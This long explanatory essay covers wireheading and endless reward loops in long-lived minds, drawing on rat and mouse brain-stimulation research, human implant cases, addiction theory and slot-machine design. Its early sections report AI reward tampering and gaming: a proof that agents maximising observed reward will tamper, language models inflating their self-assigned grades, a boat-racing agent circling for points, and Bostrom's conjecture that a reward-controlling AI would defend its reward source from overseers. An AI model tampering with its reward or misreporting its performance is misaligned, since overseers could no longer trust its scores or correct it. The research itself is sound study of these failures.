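# Wireheading and endless reward loops in very long lives, and whether warnings or commitments can prevent them

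## What wireheading is, and why a long life changes the question

Wireheading means stimulating a mind's reward system directly instead of achieving the things that reward normally tracks. A rat that presses a lever to send current into its own brain is wireheading, and so is a program that overwrites its score instead of doing the task the score measures. The term comes from science fiction, the best-known evidence comes from experiments on rats in the 1950s, and much of the recent theory comes from people who build learning programs.

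An ordinary person is unlikely to wirehead, and even in the worst case it wouldn't last long, because a person who stops eating and drinking soon dies. A mind that lived for thousands of years would have far more opportunities to start, and it might not have a body that could die this way. It could conceivably start wireheading and never stop.

### Reward, reinforcement and pleasure

A reward signal is the internal quantity, in a brain or a program, that makes a mind more likely to repeat whatever it did just before, an effect called reinforcement. In reinforcement learning, a program (the "agent") tries actions, receives a number as its reward after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes a toy case in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid, and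 its reward is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there. The paper distinguishes the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designers have in mind, from the observed reward, which is the number the agent actually receives. Normally the two agree. But a program does the counting, and an agent able to rewrite that program could receive the highest possible reward with the goal area empty.

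AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles, compares wireheading to reaching into an agent's head and turning up a counter that measures how satisfied the agent is with its situation. This simple picture is useful, but it treats as one thing two things that can occur separately in a brain.

*Can they Feel?*, a paper about brain-injured patients who are aware but cannot communicate, describes pleasure as a subjective sense of niceness or liking. It follows Berridge and Kringelbach in dividing reward into liking, wanting and learning. Liking is the pleasure felt in having a thing. Wanting is the motivation to get it, which can grow even if having it brings no pleasure. Learning covers the associations and predictions formed from past rewards. Neuroscientists did not always separate these. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* recounts that in the 1980s most of them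 thought the brain chemical dopamine produced the pleasure of food, sex and drugs. If that were true, and drugs made the dopamine system more sensitive, addicts should enjoy each dose more and need less of the drug, which doesn't match anyone's understanding of addiction.

Wireheading is defined by the reward signal rather than by pleasure, so a wirehead might be in bliss or might feel little except the urge to continue. GreaterWrong's wiki entry *Wireheading* says that the forms people usually imagine may only motivate a person to continue, but that there seems to be no reason a pleasurable form could not exist.

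### Why an agent would do it

An agent that ranks its actions only by the number it will observe should always wirehead if it can. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) proves this. The proof assumes that the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, that honest work earns at most *r* on average, with *r* below 1, and that the agent can always get a reward of 1 by tampering with the measurement. An agent that tampers at every step therefore gets the maximum reward forever. If it does honest work for one step instead, it loses at least 1 − *r* on average, and it can't make up the loss later because tampering already gives the maximum reward at every later step. This holds however heavily the agent discounts the future.

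The losses also add up. If later rewards count as much as early ones, an agent that works honestly for *n* steps gives up at least *n*(1 − *r*) in reward. With *r* at 0.9, that comes to 10 units over 100 steps and 1,000 over 10,000. A longer life therefore increases the total reward such an agent gives up by staying honest, but it doesn't strengthen the temptation at any single step.

*AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of learning agents, includes a small grid world that illustrates wireheading. One tile lets the agent alter its own sensors. Every reward then reads as about 10<sup>16</sup>, which is the largest whole number the programming language can safely handle and far more than the agent could earn by the ordinary rules.

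Africa and Ting also produced the behaviour in two small language models. They had the models do a task, grade their own work and receive the grade as reward. After training on one-sentence news summaries, Llama-3.1-8B collected a reward of about 0.95 with a measured accuracy of about 0.05. With outside grading, its reward and accuracy were both about 0.20. The experimenters had connected the grade to the reward themselves, so the result is evidence that a model will learn to exploit control over its reward when given it, but little evidence about whether a model would seek that control. The other model, Mistral-7B, inflated its grades on arithmetic but still kept an accuracy of 0.75.

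The proof depends on the premise that the agent ranks actions only by observed reward. A person offered an electrode can think of their children or a half-finished book and refuse.

### The history of the word

People imagined wireheading before the experiments on rats. In *AIs could become reward junkies* (The Next Web, 2021), Anders Sandberg and Thomas Moynihan cite the novelist Olaf Stapledon, who wrote in the 1930s of a civilisation brought down by skullcaps that stimulate the brain directly. By 1963, when the rat experiments were widely known, Isaac Asimov was worrying in print about an "addiction to end all addictions".

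The word "wireheading" seems to come from slang in fiction, and most people credit Larry Niven's stories. Accounts written for AI researchers tend to say it comes from the rat experiments, which did supply the idea. In Niven's "Death by Ecstasy" (1969), police in the year 2123 enter a small Los Angeles apartment with the kitchen in the same room and find a man dead in an armchair, a cord running from the top of his head to a wall socket. The Next Web says that Niven coined "wirehead" in this story, but that may be slightly off. The opening pages, in AbeBooks' *Death by Ecstasy*, call the device on the man's head a droud, "a current addict's transformer". In *Origin of "Wirehead"?*, a discussion on the Straight Dope message board, a reader who had browsed the whole story found only "current addiction" there, and first met "wirehead" in a Niven story of 1973. Another reader remembered the word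 from William Burroughs's *Naked Lunch* (1959). Neither report is strong evidence. A later Niven novel, excerpted by Macmillan, uses both "current addict" and "wirehead" for the same character.

### What wireheading is not

Drug addiction is the condition most similar to wireheading. Everitt and colleagues say that hedonic drugs can also count as raising reward directly, and an expanded definition of "wireheading" on GreaterWrong includes cocaine, cigarettes and even gambling, on the ground that they all feel good without achieving anything we value. This broader use is understandable, but it blurs a distinction. Addiction is a condition of wanting, whereas wireheading is something a mind does to its own reward signal. A gambler can be badly addicted while affecting the signal only through the cards, and someone with an electrode might use it for an hour on Sundays without being addicted.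 Drugs are also a clumsy way to raise the signal, because the body has to process every dose, a limit that electrical reward doesn't have. According to *Validation and extension of the reward-mountain model*, a paper on how to measure the effects of electrical reward, laboratory animals do not become satiated by it and will work tirelessly when it is strong, and the experimenter can set its timing and strength precisely.

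Living in a simulation differs from wireheading because the reward still comes from events, even if the events are unreal. A mind could spend ten thousand years in simulated worlds without doing the same thing twice. Sandberg and Moynihan describe a thought experiment from a 1975 philosophy paper, in which warehouses are full of people on cots, each wearing a "pleasure helmet", and then a "super-pleasure helmet" that would also simulate writing a symphony or meeting God. Only the plain helmet is a wireheading device. The super-pleasure helmet, like the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, gives reward through simulated events.

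*Wireheading Done Right* (2016), an essay that aims to give wireheading a fair hearing, defines wireheads as beings who have changed their reward architecture to be happy all the time. *Wireheading as a Possible Contributor to Civilizational Decline* also mentions enthusiasts for a "positive wireheading". Whether this is wireheading in the strict sense depends on how the change works. Suppose an evening with friends is worth 5 to someone, a walk 3 and a toothache −4. Adding 10 to everything makes the values 15, 13 and 6. The person feels better, but still prefers friends to a walk and still goes to the dentist. Setting every value to 100 instead would make the evening and the toothache equal, leaving the person no basis for preferring one to the other. Even adding 10 is harmless only if the extra 10 arrives whatever the person does. If it arrives only when the person presses a button, it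 reinforces pressing the button.

The last confusion concerns programs that exploit a badly designed score without breaking any rule. In 2016 researchers trained an AI on a boat-racing game that gave points for items along the course. It learned to skid in an endless circle, collecting items as they reappeared, and never finished the race. Sandberg and Moynihan count this as wireheading. Everitt and colleagues would not, because their term, reward tampering, excludes "gaming" a reward function. The boat's score worked as its designers had written it, but they had written the wrong score. By contrast, some versions of Super Mario have a real bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making certain sequences of moves. An agent that used the bug to set its own score would be tampering. The narrower usage is worth keeping because, as Africa and Ting point out, the remedies differ. A gamed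 score needs better design, while preventing wireheading requires a system in which the agent cannot interfere with the measurement.

### Three kinds of loop

The boat is stuck in a reward loop, although it is not wireheading. "Reward loop" is the broader term, and it means a short pattern of experience or action that a mind keeps repeating because reward follows. A reward loop becomes a trapping state, which probability theorists call an absorbing state, when the mind in it never chooses to leave. Long-lived minds could get into such loops in at least three ways.

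One form of wireheading is direct stimulation, by an electrode in a brain or an edit to a variable in a program. The loop can be as short as a single action, and it needs nothing from the outside world except a power supply.

Another kind of reward loop leaves the reward signal alone and arranges the world around it. The psychologist B. F. Skinner built chambers, now called Skinner boxes, in which an animal presses a lever or pecks at a disc to get food. The food may come after every tenth press, for example, or after an unpredictable number of them. The food is real and the animal's brain responds to it as it would to any food, but the schedule of delivery keeps the animal at the lever. Slot machines pay out on a similar principle, and a long-lived mind might encounter far better-designed ones.

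The strangest route into an endless loop is open only to a mind that can be reset. One example is an emulation, a person's mind run as software, which can be copied, paused, sped up, reset or edited. Suppose it enjoys a perfect afternoon and is then offered the chance to repeat it. It accepts, and the computer restores its state to noon. If the program is deterministic and receives the same inputs, the afternoon unfolds exactly as before, thought for thought, and the mind accepts again every time. Boredom cannot build up because the mind keeps no memory of the earlier afternoons. The loop requires no change to the mind's reward system and no foolish desire.

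### Minds that do not wear out

Three sorts of mind might live long enough for this to matter: a human being whose life medicine has greatly extended, an emulation, and a conscious artificial mind, if there can be one. They differ in what they could do to themselves. The extended human still has a body, which needs food and sleep and can die. The man in Niven's story escaped his loop only by dying, as most fictional wireheads do. Herbert W. Franke's novel *The Orchid Cage* (1963) removes that escape. Its machines, built to maximise human happiness, keep people alive as disembodied pleasure centres that can feel only the same bliss. An emulation would need no such caretakers, because it does not starve and can run for as long as somebody supplies the electricity.

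Software minds might also be capable of self-modification, the deliberate change of one's own desires, feelings or memory. A person who wants to spend every day at the lever must contend with hunger, boredom and perhaps shame, but a mind that can edit itself could delete all of these, along with the wish to stop. Copying and resetting make exact repetition possible, but they also allow a rescue no human addict has had, since friends could restore the mind from a copy made before the loop began. The friends would have to act quickly, because a mind running a thousand times faster than theirs would live through about nineteen years of the loop if they took a week to notice.

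Rescuers might also meet resistance. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has conjectured, as The Next Web reports, that a superhuman agent controlling its own reward would use its productivity and cunning to protect the source of that reward from disruption. It would not be in the stupor that makes it easy for others to step in when a human is addicted.

The evidence for this is indirect. *Wireheading as a Possible Contributor to Civilizational Decline* says that the few known human cases were accidental and involved only part of the reward system. Whether any artificial system is conscious is unsettled. The circling boat and the self-grading language models show something about how reward shapes behaviour, but they are not evidence that either system enjoyed anything. If no artificial system can be conscious, a program caught in a loop is only malfunctioning, and the concern is limited to extended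 human lives and any emulations that do carry a person's experience forward.

Sandberg and Moynihan doubt that a slide into artificial pleasure is among the most pressing risks civilisation faces, and for people with ordinary lifespans that seems right. But the risk adds up over a longer life. A one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of falling into a loop comes to about 5 per cent over fifty years and more than 99 per cent over five thousand, if the yearly chance stays the same and the mind learns nothing along the way. Both assumptions are open to doubt, and a loop that a mind leaves after a month is not a catastrophe. How serious is the danger to a mind that may live for thousands of years? Can such a mind avert it by knowing about the trap beforehand, or by making binding commitments while it still wants to stay out?

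## What reward stimulation does to animals and people

The experiments behind the idea of wireheading began by accident in 1953, when James Olds and Peter Milner of McGill University in Montreal were studying a part of the brainstem that controls arousal. Rats tended to avoid places where they had received a small electric current in that region, but one of Olds's rats kept returning to the place where it had been stimulated. Its electrode had missed the target and ended up near the base of the forebrain, as Peter Shizgal recounts in *Brain Stimulation Reward*, a review of the research that followed.

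Olds described the early tests in *Scientific American* in 1956, in a passage reproduced on HedWeb's page *James Olds*. The experimenters gave the rat a pulse of current whenever it walked into one corner of a box, and soon found they could steer it almost anywhere by rewarding each step in the right direction. Then they withheld food for 24 hours and put the rat on a T-shaped runway with mash at the end of each arm. They delivered the current halfway down the right arm, and the rat stopped there every time and never went on to the food. The first animal given its own lever pressed it about once every five seconds. When the experimenter switched off the current after half an hour, the rat pressed about seven more times and then went to sleep.

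*Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (Olds and Milner, 1954) reported the discovery that electrical stimulation of the brain can act as a reward. In Olds's box, a rat stepped on the pedal about 25 times in the first hour even if nothing happened, because the pedal lay in front of the only opening, and five times an hour or less after that. *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) counted 200 or more presses an hour when the pedal delivered rewarding current, about 5,000 with electrodes at the back of the hypothalamus, and as many as 7,000 at one site in the midbrain. The hypothalamus is a small structure at the base of the brain that helps control hunger, thirst and sex. In one early survey of 76 electrodes, rats sought the current at 36 sites, avoided it at 11, and were indifferent at the other 29.

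Olds tested whether these animals wanted the current or whether it only made them press compulsively in a small, confined box. He had hungry rats run a maze with a pedal at the end, and timed their first run each day, before they had received any current. That time fell from over 100 seconds on the first day to about 50, then 30, then 12 on later days, because the rats remembered the current overnight and hurried to get it. They would also cross an electrified grid for it, tolerating more painful shocks to the feet than rats that had gone 24 hours without food would accept for a meal.

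Rats tested for an hour a day also usually kept pressing at the same rate for as many months as Olds tested them. One rat with continuous access pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and resumed at the same rate. But how long a rat persisted depended on where the electrode was. A rat with an electrode in the septal area, further forward in the brain, pressed 1,000 times when given an hour and no more than that when given a whole day, so it seems to have become sated.

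Shizgal suggests that most of the others never did because pressing a lever for current, unlike eating, leaves nothing in the body to signal that it is time to stop. Rossi, Sukharnikova and colleagues (2013), in *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra*, let mice press a lever to activate dopamine-producing neurons with light, and their pressing also didn't tail off as it does with food.

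*The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* (2022) repeats a second-hand, unpublished account of macaques that would not let go of the device that triggered their stimulation. One experimenter couldn't pry it loose and had to wait for the animal to release it, until a mechanic at the air-force base where the work took place rigged up an aircraft landing-gear motor to pull it away.

### Do rats press until they starve?

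The most famous claim about these experiments, that a rat with a lever will ignore food until it dies, comes largely from Routtenberg and Lindy (1965), *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation*. According to Shizgal, the rats could get food only in a chamber where strong stimulation was also available, and they starved because they worked for the current instead of eating. The experimenters were also restricting the rats' food, as the paper's full title shows by ending with "under conditions of deprivation".

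Restricted feeding is hard on rats. They normally eat several meals a night and sleep through much of the day, and they can take up to two weeks to learn to eat enough in a short daytime session. *Self-Starvation in the Rat* (Boakes, 2007) reviews a series of experiments in which rats on such schedules starved with only a running wheel and no electrode. In the original version, from 1967, ten rats could eat for one hour a day and use a wheel freely, and the experimenters had to remove all ten within fourteen days because of weight loss. The rats were running more and more while eating less than rats with no wheel.

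Small changes to how the animals are fed can keep them from starving. Boakes and a colleague gave eight wheel-running rats wet mash, and none lost enough weight to be removed from the experiment, compared with six of eight fed dry pellets. Rats that had two weeks to get used to the feeding hour before they were given a wheel ate almost twice as much as rats that started both at once. So an animal with access to an attractive activity can starve because it has only a brief, badly timed chance to eat and the activity interferes with its adapting to that schedule.

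This doesn't make the 1965 result an artefact, since those rats had food within reach and worked for the current instead. But it favours a narrower reading, that rats can choose strong stimulation over food when food is scarce and the two compete for the same time. The little evidence available suggests that rats don't starve when food is always there. In *Continuous opportunity for reinforcing brain stimulation*, Valenstein and Beer (1964) left one rat with a working lever for 20 days. It averaged 29.2 presses a minute over the entire period, or about 840,000 presses, and showed no sign of stopping when the experimenters ended the test. It must have taken breaks, since no rat lives for 20 days without water.

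Furlanetti, Döbrössy and colleagues (2015), in *Feasibility and Safety of Continuous and Chronic Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation*, investigated whether doctors could safely stimulate the medial forebrain bundle in people with severe depression. This tract of nerve fibres runs through the hypothalamus and forms part of the reward system. They stimulated it in twelve rats day and night for three to six weeks, with no lever to press and with food and water always available. The rats ate about a quarter less at first and lost 4 to 6 per cent of their weight, then regained it within 16 to 25 days with the current still on. On the first day they moved around their cages about four times as much as usual, but this also wore off. Tests of anxiety and despair found no change.

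Furlanetti and colleagues say that this "unambiguously" refutes the idea that stimulating the tract overrides the need to eat. That goes too far, because their rats never had to choose between stimulation and food. As they point out, a rat that presses a lever learns that pressing brings the reward, while a rat under constant current has nothing to learn and no action to repeat. Current in the reward system did not by itself stop the animals from living more or less normally. The danger seems to arise when an animal can do something to get more of it.

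### People with electrodes

There is much less evidence from people, and it comes from patients who were already ill. In the 1950s and 1960s the psychiatrist Robert Heath, at Tulane University in New Orleans, implanted electrodes in a number of patients and let some of them control the current. Several early reports describe pleasure. But Heath's *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963), which follows two patients, concludes that people will also stimulate some regions at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure. One of the two pressed most often at a site that brought him close to a memory he could never quite recall. He found this frustrating and kept pressing to try to retrieve it.

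That is an odd sort of reward. Someone who counted this man's presses but couldn't ask him about them would probably have concluded that he was enjoying himself, so we should be cautious about concluding the same of the rats.

The clearest case of a person caught in such a loop is a 48-year-old woman described in *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy et al., 1986), which Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) quotes at length. Her doctors had put an electrode in her thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, to treat chronic pain, and the current also gave her erotic sensations. At the worst, she stimulated herself all day and neglected her hygiene and her family. She developed a chronic sore on the fingertip she used to turn the dial, and often tampered with the device to get a stronger current. In the two years before the report, she also had frequent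 attacks of anxiety and spells of feeling unreal, and at times did almost nothing else.

She was aware of the problem. At times she begged for someone to limit her access to the stimulator, but each time she demanded it back after a short break. By then she presumably knew more about the device than anyone, but that knowledge didn't stop her from demanding it.

Portenoy and colleagues concluded from the case that people can become addicted to deep brain stimulation. The case does show this, but one case can't show how often it would happen. Doctors write up unusual cases, and most people with brain implants have electrodes in other places and can't adjust the current as they please. Still, a patient treated in Tübingen also wanted more stimulation, and asked his doctors to turn up a current that already made him feel very good.

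### Wanting and liking

The woman evidently enjoyed her long days at the dial at first, but it's hard to say whether she still did by the end. The distinction between wanting and liking is meant for cases like this, in which a person may keep seeking a reward she no longer enjoys.

Wanting, liking and learning are separate processes, but in ordinary life they usually follow one another. The smell of coffee draws someone to the kitchen, they enjoy the coffee, and their brain learns that the smell predicts something good, so the smell attracts them slightly more the next day. Because we mostly come to want what we have liked, it is easy to mistake the three processes for one. Olds titled his 1956 article "Pleasure Centers in the Brain", and most people who watch a rat press a lever to stimulate its brain assume that the stimulation feels good.

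A few kinds of evidence support separating wanting a reward from liking it. Rats eat sweet food differently from food they dislike, and the neuroscientist Kent Berridge and co-workers use this behaviour as an indicator of liking. According to Shizgal, when an experimenter turns on the current at brain sites that rats will work to stimulate, the signs of liking don't get stronger and may get weaker. In people, partly blocking dopamine production reduced drug craving without consistently reducing the euphoria the volunteers reported. Many long-term drug users also say they still crave a drug that no longer makes them high. Some researchers, notably Roy Wise, dispute the interpretation of the rat work. Wise thinks pleasure normally, though not inevitably, accompanies this kind of motivation.

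How could a brain come to want something intensely without enjoying it? One explanation comes from machine learning. Suppose the brain keeps an estimate *V* of how good it is to press the lever, and after each press corrects the estimate by a fraction of the error, which is the difference between the reward *r* it received and the reward it expected:

*V* ← *V* + *α*(*r* − *V*)

If *r* is 10 and *α* is 0.1, the estimate goes to 1, then 1.9, then 2.71, and levels off near 10. By then the reward is no longer a surprise, so the error is close to zero and learning stops. Bursts of dopamine behave a lot like this error. Suppose the electrode produces the burst directly, so that the brain registers an error of 10 at every press, whatever it expected. The estimate then rises by 1 each time, reaches 100 after a hundred presses, and keeps going until it hits some physical limit. On this view, the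 rat is the victim of what Shizgal calls "a hallucination of value", because its estimate keeps rising even though the lever has not improved.

Rats go on choosing a stronger current over a weaker one after long experience, and Shizgal also explains why the simple version fails to predict this. If every burst pushed the estimate up, a weak current should eventually raise it to the same ceiling as a strong one, and an experienced rat should have no preference. One possible repair is that electric current mostly reaches the dopamine neurons through other cells, so an inhibitory signal could cancel the part of the burst that the brain already expected. Light aimed straight at the dopamine neurons would largely bypass this inhibition.

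Wanting a drug can grow over months of use and persist after the use stops. Terry Robinson and Berridge have argued since 1993 that this happens because the wanting system becomes sensitised. In the latest statement of their theory, *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?* (2026), they argue that in vulnerable people, repeated and intermittent use makes the brain's dopamine-related systems react more strongly to the drug and to anything that signals it, such as a place or a syringe. These systems produce wanting, while other circuits produce liking, so the wanting set off by a cue keeps growing even if liking stays the same or declines. The change is very persistent, and the urges can return for years after a person has stopped.

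Robinson and Berridge want to explain why someone who sincerely resolves to abstain, is no longer in withdrawal or distress, and doesn't expect to enjoy the drug much takes it anyway. Their theory doesn't cover all drug users, or even all heavy users. They say that many users may never become sensitised, and that these people may not find it unduly hard to stop once withdrawal is over and their other troubles have eased.

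Critics reply that the theory fits cocaine better than heroin. In one brain-imaging study, 50 milligrams of heroin gave dependent users a high without measurable dopamine release. Robinson and Berridge answer that the imaging method is insensitive and that these users were on methadone and had taken their last dose only a day before, when tolerance tends to mask sensitisation. They estimate that the 8 to 9 per cent change another team found with morphine could reflect a roughly fivefold rise in dopamine. They concede that the human evidence is scant and somewhat contradictory. This dispute matters less for wireheading, because an electrode or an edit to a program could act on the wanting system directly, even if heroin does not.

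If wanting and liking can come apart, a reward loop can take four forms:

| Wanting | Liking | Would it hold the mind? | Would it please the mind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Strong | Yes | Yes |
| Strong | Weak | Yes | No |
| Weak | Strong | Only if the mind judges it worth staying | Yes |
| Weak | Weak | No | No |

People usually imagine a wirehead pressing a lever because it feels good, and Portenoy's patient may have started that way. In the worst state, a mind would press forever and get almost nothing from it, and an onlooker watching the lever could not tell the difference. Heath's patient with the elusive memory came close to this state, as does a drug user who still craves the drug but no longer gets high.

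The third is less familiar, and the animal experiments reveal little about it because they measure lever pressing. Imagine a device that produces deep contentment and no urge to switch it on again. Its owner could leave whenever there was a reason to, as people get out of a warm bath. The owner might still stay for a thousand years, but it would be because they had thought about it and concluded that nothing else was better. An argument could change that conclusion, but it would probably do little against the pull that brought Portenoy's patient back to her dial.

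A designer of a safe source of bliss would have to increase liking without changing wanting. This is difficult in brain tissue because reward circuits lie close together and current spreads to whatever is near the electrode. An emulation that could adjust its own circuits one at a time might be able to do it, but mistakenly increasing wanting instead of liking would be very harmful.

### Who gets caught

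Robinson and Berridge's point about vulnerable people leaves open how many minds are vulnerable. Animal researchers usually test this by punishing animals for seeking the reward and counting how many continue.

In *Corticostriatal Activity Driving Compulsive Reward Seeking*, Harada, Pascoli and colleagues (2021) used optogenetics to stimulate the dopamine neurons of 80 mice directly. They made the neurons sensitive to light and implanted an optic fibre above them. To earn a burst of light, a mouse had to work at one lever for an unpredictable time, about a minute, until a second lever appeared that switched on the laser. Once the mice had learned this, the experimenters began shocking their feet in 30 per cent of the trials. Over five days the mice split into two distinct groups. Fifty mice (62.5 per cent) kept completing most of their trials, and thirty gave up on most of theirs. How hard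 a mouse had worked before the shocks began did not predict which group it would join.

That is a much larger share than is usual with drugs. In a similar experiment with cocaine, *Cell-type specific synaptic plasticity in dorsal striatum* (2022) found that 8 of 35 mice, about 23 per cent, persisted despite punishment. The two experiments differed in the strength and timing of the shocks, so the gap may be somewhat smaller than it looks. But a gap in this direction is what one would expect if stimulating dopamine neurons directly is a stronger lure than a drug that reaches them through the blood.

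Nobody knows why some mice persist and others stop. An earlier experiment by the same research group found the same kind of split in genetically identical mice, according to Medical Xpress' *Drugs of abuse* (2018), and the researchers could only suggest that the animals' different life experiences had affected how their genes worked. They did find that in persistent mice, the connections from the orbitofrontal cortex, which helps weigh up outcomes, to the dorsal striatum, which is involved in habits, had become permanently stronger. Pascoli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic synaptic plasticity underlying compulsion in a model of addiction*, then artificially strengthened these connections in mice that had given up, and those mice began to press compulsively. Weakening the connections in persistent mice had the opposite effect.

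However, persistence need not mean stronger wanting. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Superior colliculus modulates the compulsion in a model of addiction with foot-shock*, found the same division in their mice. They measured how many times each animal would poke its nose into a hole for one more burst of light as the required number of pokes rose, and the two groups made about the same effort. But in the mice that persisted, the shock produced a weaker response in the superior colliculus, a midbrain region that helps to organise defence against threats. When the experimenters raised activity there, those mice stimulated themselves less. Some minds may therefore stay in a reward loop because they feel its harmful effects too weakly.

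Genetically identical mice with no obvious difference in their earlier behaviour can end up in opposite groups. If a mind could be copied, one copy's safe experience with an electrode would therefore be poor evidence that another copy could try it safely after a few decades of a different life. However, the compulsion in these mice had a known location and the experimenters could reverse it. Doctors can't do that for most addicts, though many people who become addicted eventually stop.

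Most of the animals described so far were alone in a box with a lever and had very little else to do. Marco Venniro, Yavin Shaham and colleagues gave rats a social alternative in *Volitional Social Interaction Prevents Drug Addiction in Rat Models* (2018). They trained rats to press one lever for methamphetamine or heroin and another to open a door to a companion, then made them choose between the two. Both males and females overwhelmingly chose the companion at every dose, even rats that scored high on measures modelled on the psychiatric criteria for addiction.

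The preference weakened if the companion arrived after a delay or if choosing the companion brought a shock. The alternative in this experiment was a drug, and rats might have preferred hypothalamic stimulation to the companion, as they sometimes preferred it to food. Still, the result changes how one reads the older experiments, because a rat's persistence in pressing the lever depends partly on what else is in the cage and how soon the rat can have it.

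## Scheduled rewards: how a "Skinner box" holds a mind without an electrode

How long a rat keeps pressing a lever also depends on when its rewards come, whether the reward is food or electric current. An experimenter can therefore keep an animal pressing for hours without putting an electrode in its brain. Psychologists call this kind of training operant conditioning. Skinner varied its schedule, the rule that determines which presses earn food.

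The simplest schedule is continuous, with food after every press. A ratio schedule delivers food after a certain number of presses, which can be fixed or variable. An interval schedule rewards the first press after a certain time has passed, which can also be fixed or variable. Checking the letterbox is a variable-interval activity, since looking more often doesn't bring the post any sooner. A slot machine is closer to a variable-ratio schedule, because more spins bring more wins.

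According to *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, a paper that applies reward learning to teaching autistic people, animals learn quickly when every press brings food but stop pressing soon after the food stops. Variable-ratio schedules produce faster, steadier pressing that continues much longer without food.

### Why an unpredictable reward is hard to give up

If an experimenter unplugs the feeder, the rat can't see this and can judge only by how many presses in a row have gone unrewarded. The table gives the chance of an unrewarded run of a given length, starting just after a reward, if the feeder were still working.

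| Unpaid presses in a row | Every press pays | Every tenth press pays | Each press has a 1 in 10 chance of paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 90% |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 35% |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 12% |
| 44 | 0 | 0 | 1% |

If every press used to bring a reward, a single failure proves that something has changed. If every tenth press did, ten failures in a row prove it. But if each press had a one-in-ten chance, the probability of *n* failures in a row is 0.9<sup>*n*</sup>, which never reaches zero. A rat that gave up only when the probability of its losing streak fell below 1 in 100 would press 44 times.

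Rats presumably don't calculate this, but they behave somewhat as if they did. Animals persist longer when the rewards that stopped were unreliable. This is called the partial reinforcement extinction effect, and *Avian Emotions*, a review of fear and frustration in birds, calls it ubiquitous across many species and conditions. One explanation is that unreliable rewards make it harder to notice when rewards have ended. *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* points to a learning program that shows the same effect because it uses the time since its last reward to judge what situation it is in. *Affective–associative two-process theory* describes another explanation, that animals stop after missing a certain number of expected rewards. If that number is five, a rat stops after 5 presses if every press used to be rewarded, and after about 50 if one in ten was.

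All this concerns what happens after the rewards end. While the rewards continue, the loop needs such persistence only to carry the mind through dry spells, but a longer life is likely to include longer ones. Even with the feeder working perfectly, a mind that always quit after 44 failures in a row would hit such a run by chance after about 1,000 presses on average. Whoever ran the feeder could easily prevent this by limiting dry spells to 30 presses.

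### Players who don't want to win

Slot machines are the closest thing to a Skinner box that people enter voluntarily. *Vitality structures in 'addictive' game design* recounts that Skinner remarked in the 1950s that gambling-house owners had long known how well scheduled rewards work. Frequent gamblers also keep responding longer than occasional ones after rewards end. But *Why are Some Games More Addictive than Others* notes that the evidence for this is sparse, and that long exposure to gambling might itself have caused the difference.

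In an article drawn from her book *Addiction by Design* (2012), the anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll describes Las Vegas gamblers who don't fit the simple picture of an animal working for a payout. One of them, Julie, told her, "It's not about winning, it's about continuing to play." Patsy, a welfare officer, played video poker before work, at lunch, on her breaks and all weekend, and often slept in her van in the car park. A royal flush annoyed her because she had to wait for someone to come and pay her. Another player, Sharon, would sooner gamble a jackpot away than stop to cash it out.

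These gamblers wanted "the zone", a trance in which time, money and other people stop mattering. Sharon bought a litre of Pepsi and two packs of cigarettes before sitting down so that no waitress would interrupt her. Some players stayed at the machines for seventeen hours or a whole weekend. It's unclear whether they enjoyed it. A psychologist who treated such gamblers told Schüll that they described numbness and escape rather than excitement. But *Contrasting Mind-Wandering, (Dark) Flow, and Affect* cites research in which problem gamblers reported positive feelings in this state. Some psychologists call it "dark flow".

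If Schüll is right, these people keep playing mostly for the absorption that comes with the next hand, so a losing streak does little to drive them away while they have credit. The zone ends when they run out of money or when something outside the game requires them to stop. Julie would run to a payphone to cancel appointments so that she could play for three more hours. A mind that needed no job and never ran out of credit would have neither reason to stop. But free play might not hold that mind, because Schüll argues that money must be at stake before a player can stop caring about it.

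Schüll looked for people in serious trouble and met some through Gamblers Anonymous, so her account doesn't describe most gamblers. MIT News' *Understanding gambling addiction* puts disordered gambling at 1 to 2 per cent of Americans, though this group can provide 30 to 60 per cent of the revenue from gambling machines. The owners therefore have a strong reason to build machines that suit disordered gamblers.

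### Near misses, false wins and speed

Designers can adjust more than the odds, and their best-known trick is the near miss, such as two cherries and a lemon where three cherries would win. Skinner thought almost winning encouraged people to play on, and many later writers have repeated this. In a random game, a near miss carries no information about the next spin, unlike a near miss in basketball, which helps a player improve the next shot.

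Pisklak, Yong and Spetch (2019), in *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines*, reviewed half a century of experiments and found surprisingly little support for the idea that near misses keep people playing. In one much-cited study, people who had seen near misses on 30 per cent of spins made about ten more plays after the wins stopped, compared with six or seven for people who had seen them on 15 or 45 per cent, but individuals varied so widely that the averages aren't very trustworthy. In another, every win followed a near miss, so near misses predicted wins, which they don't in a casino. Pisklak and colleagues then tested pigeons and people, and found that near misses kept neither playing longer than ordinary losses did. Near misses may still change how a session feels or how fast someone bets, but they probably aren't what keeps people playing.

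False wins look more important. If a player stakes £1 across several lines and gets 50p back, many machines play celebratory music even though the player has lost 50p. In *Cue the sad trombone*, Myles, Bennett and Newall (2026) made 1,904 bets on 26 popular British online slots and had 203 real wins and 197 returns smaller than the stake. A player who mistook all the small returns for wins would think they were winning about twice as often as they were. British rules forbid celebrating these returns, but 17 of the 26 games still used sounds associated with winning. The paper also cites an analysis of real gambling records in which people were more likely to keep playing after these disguised losses than after ordinary losses.

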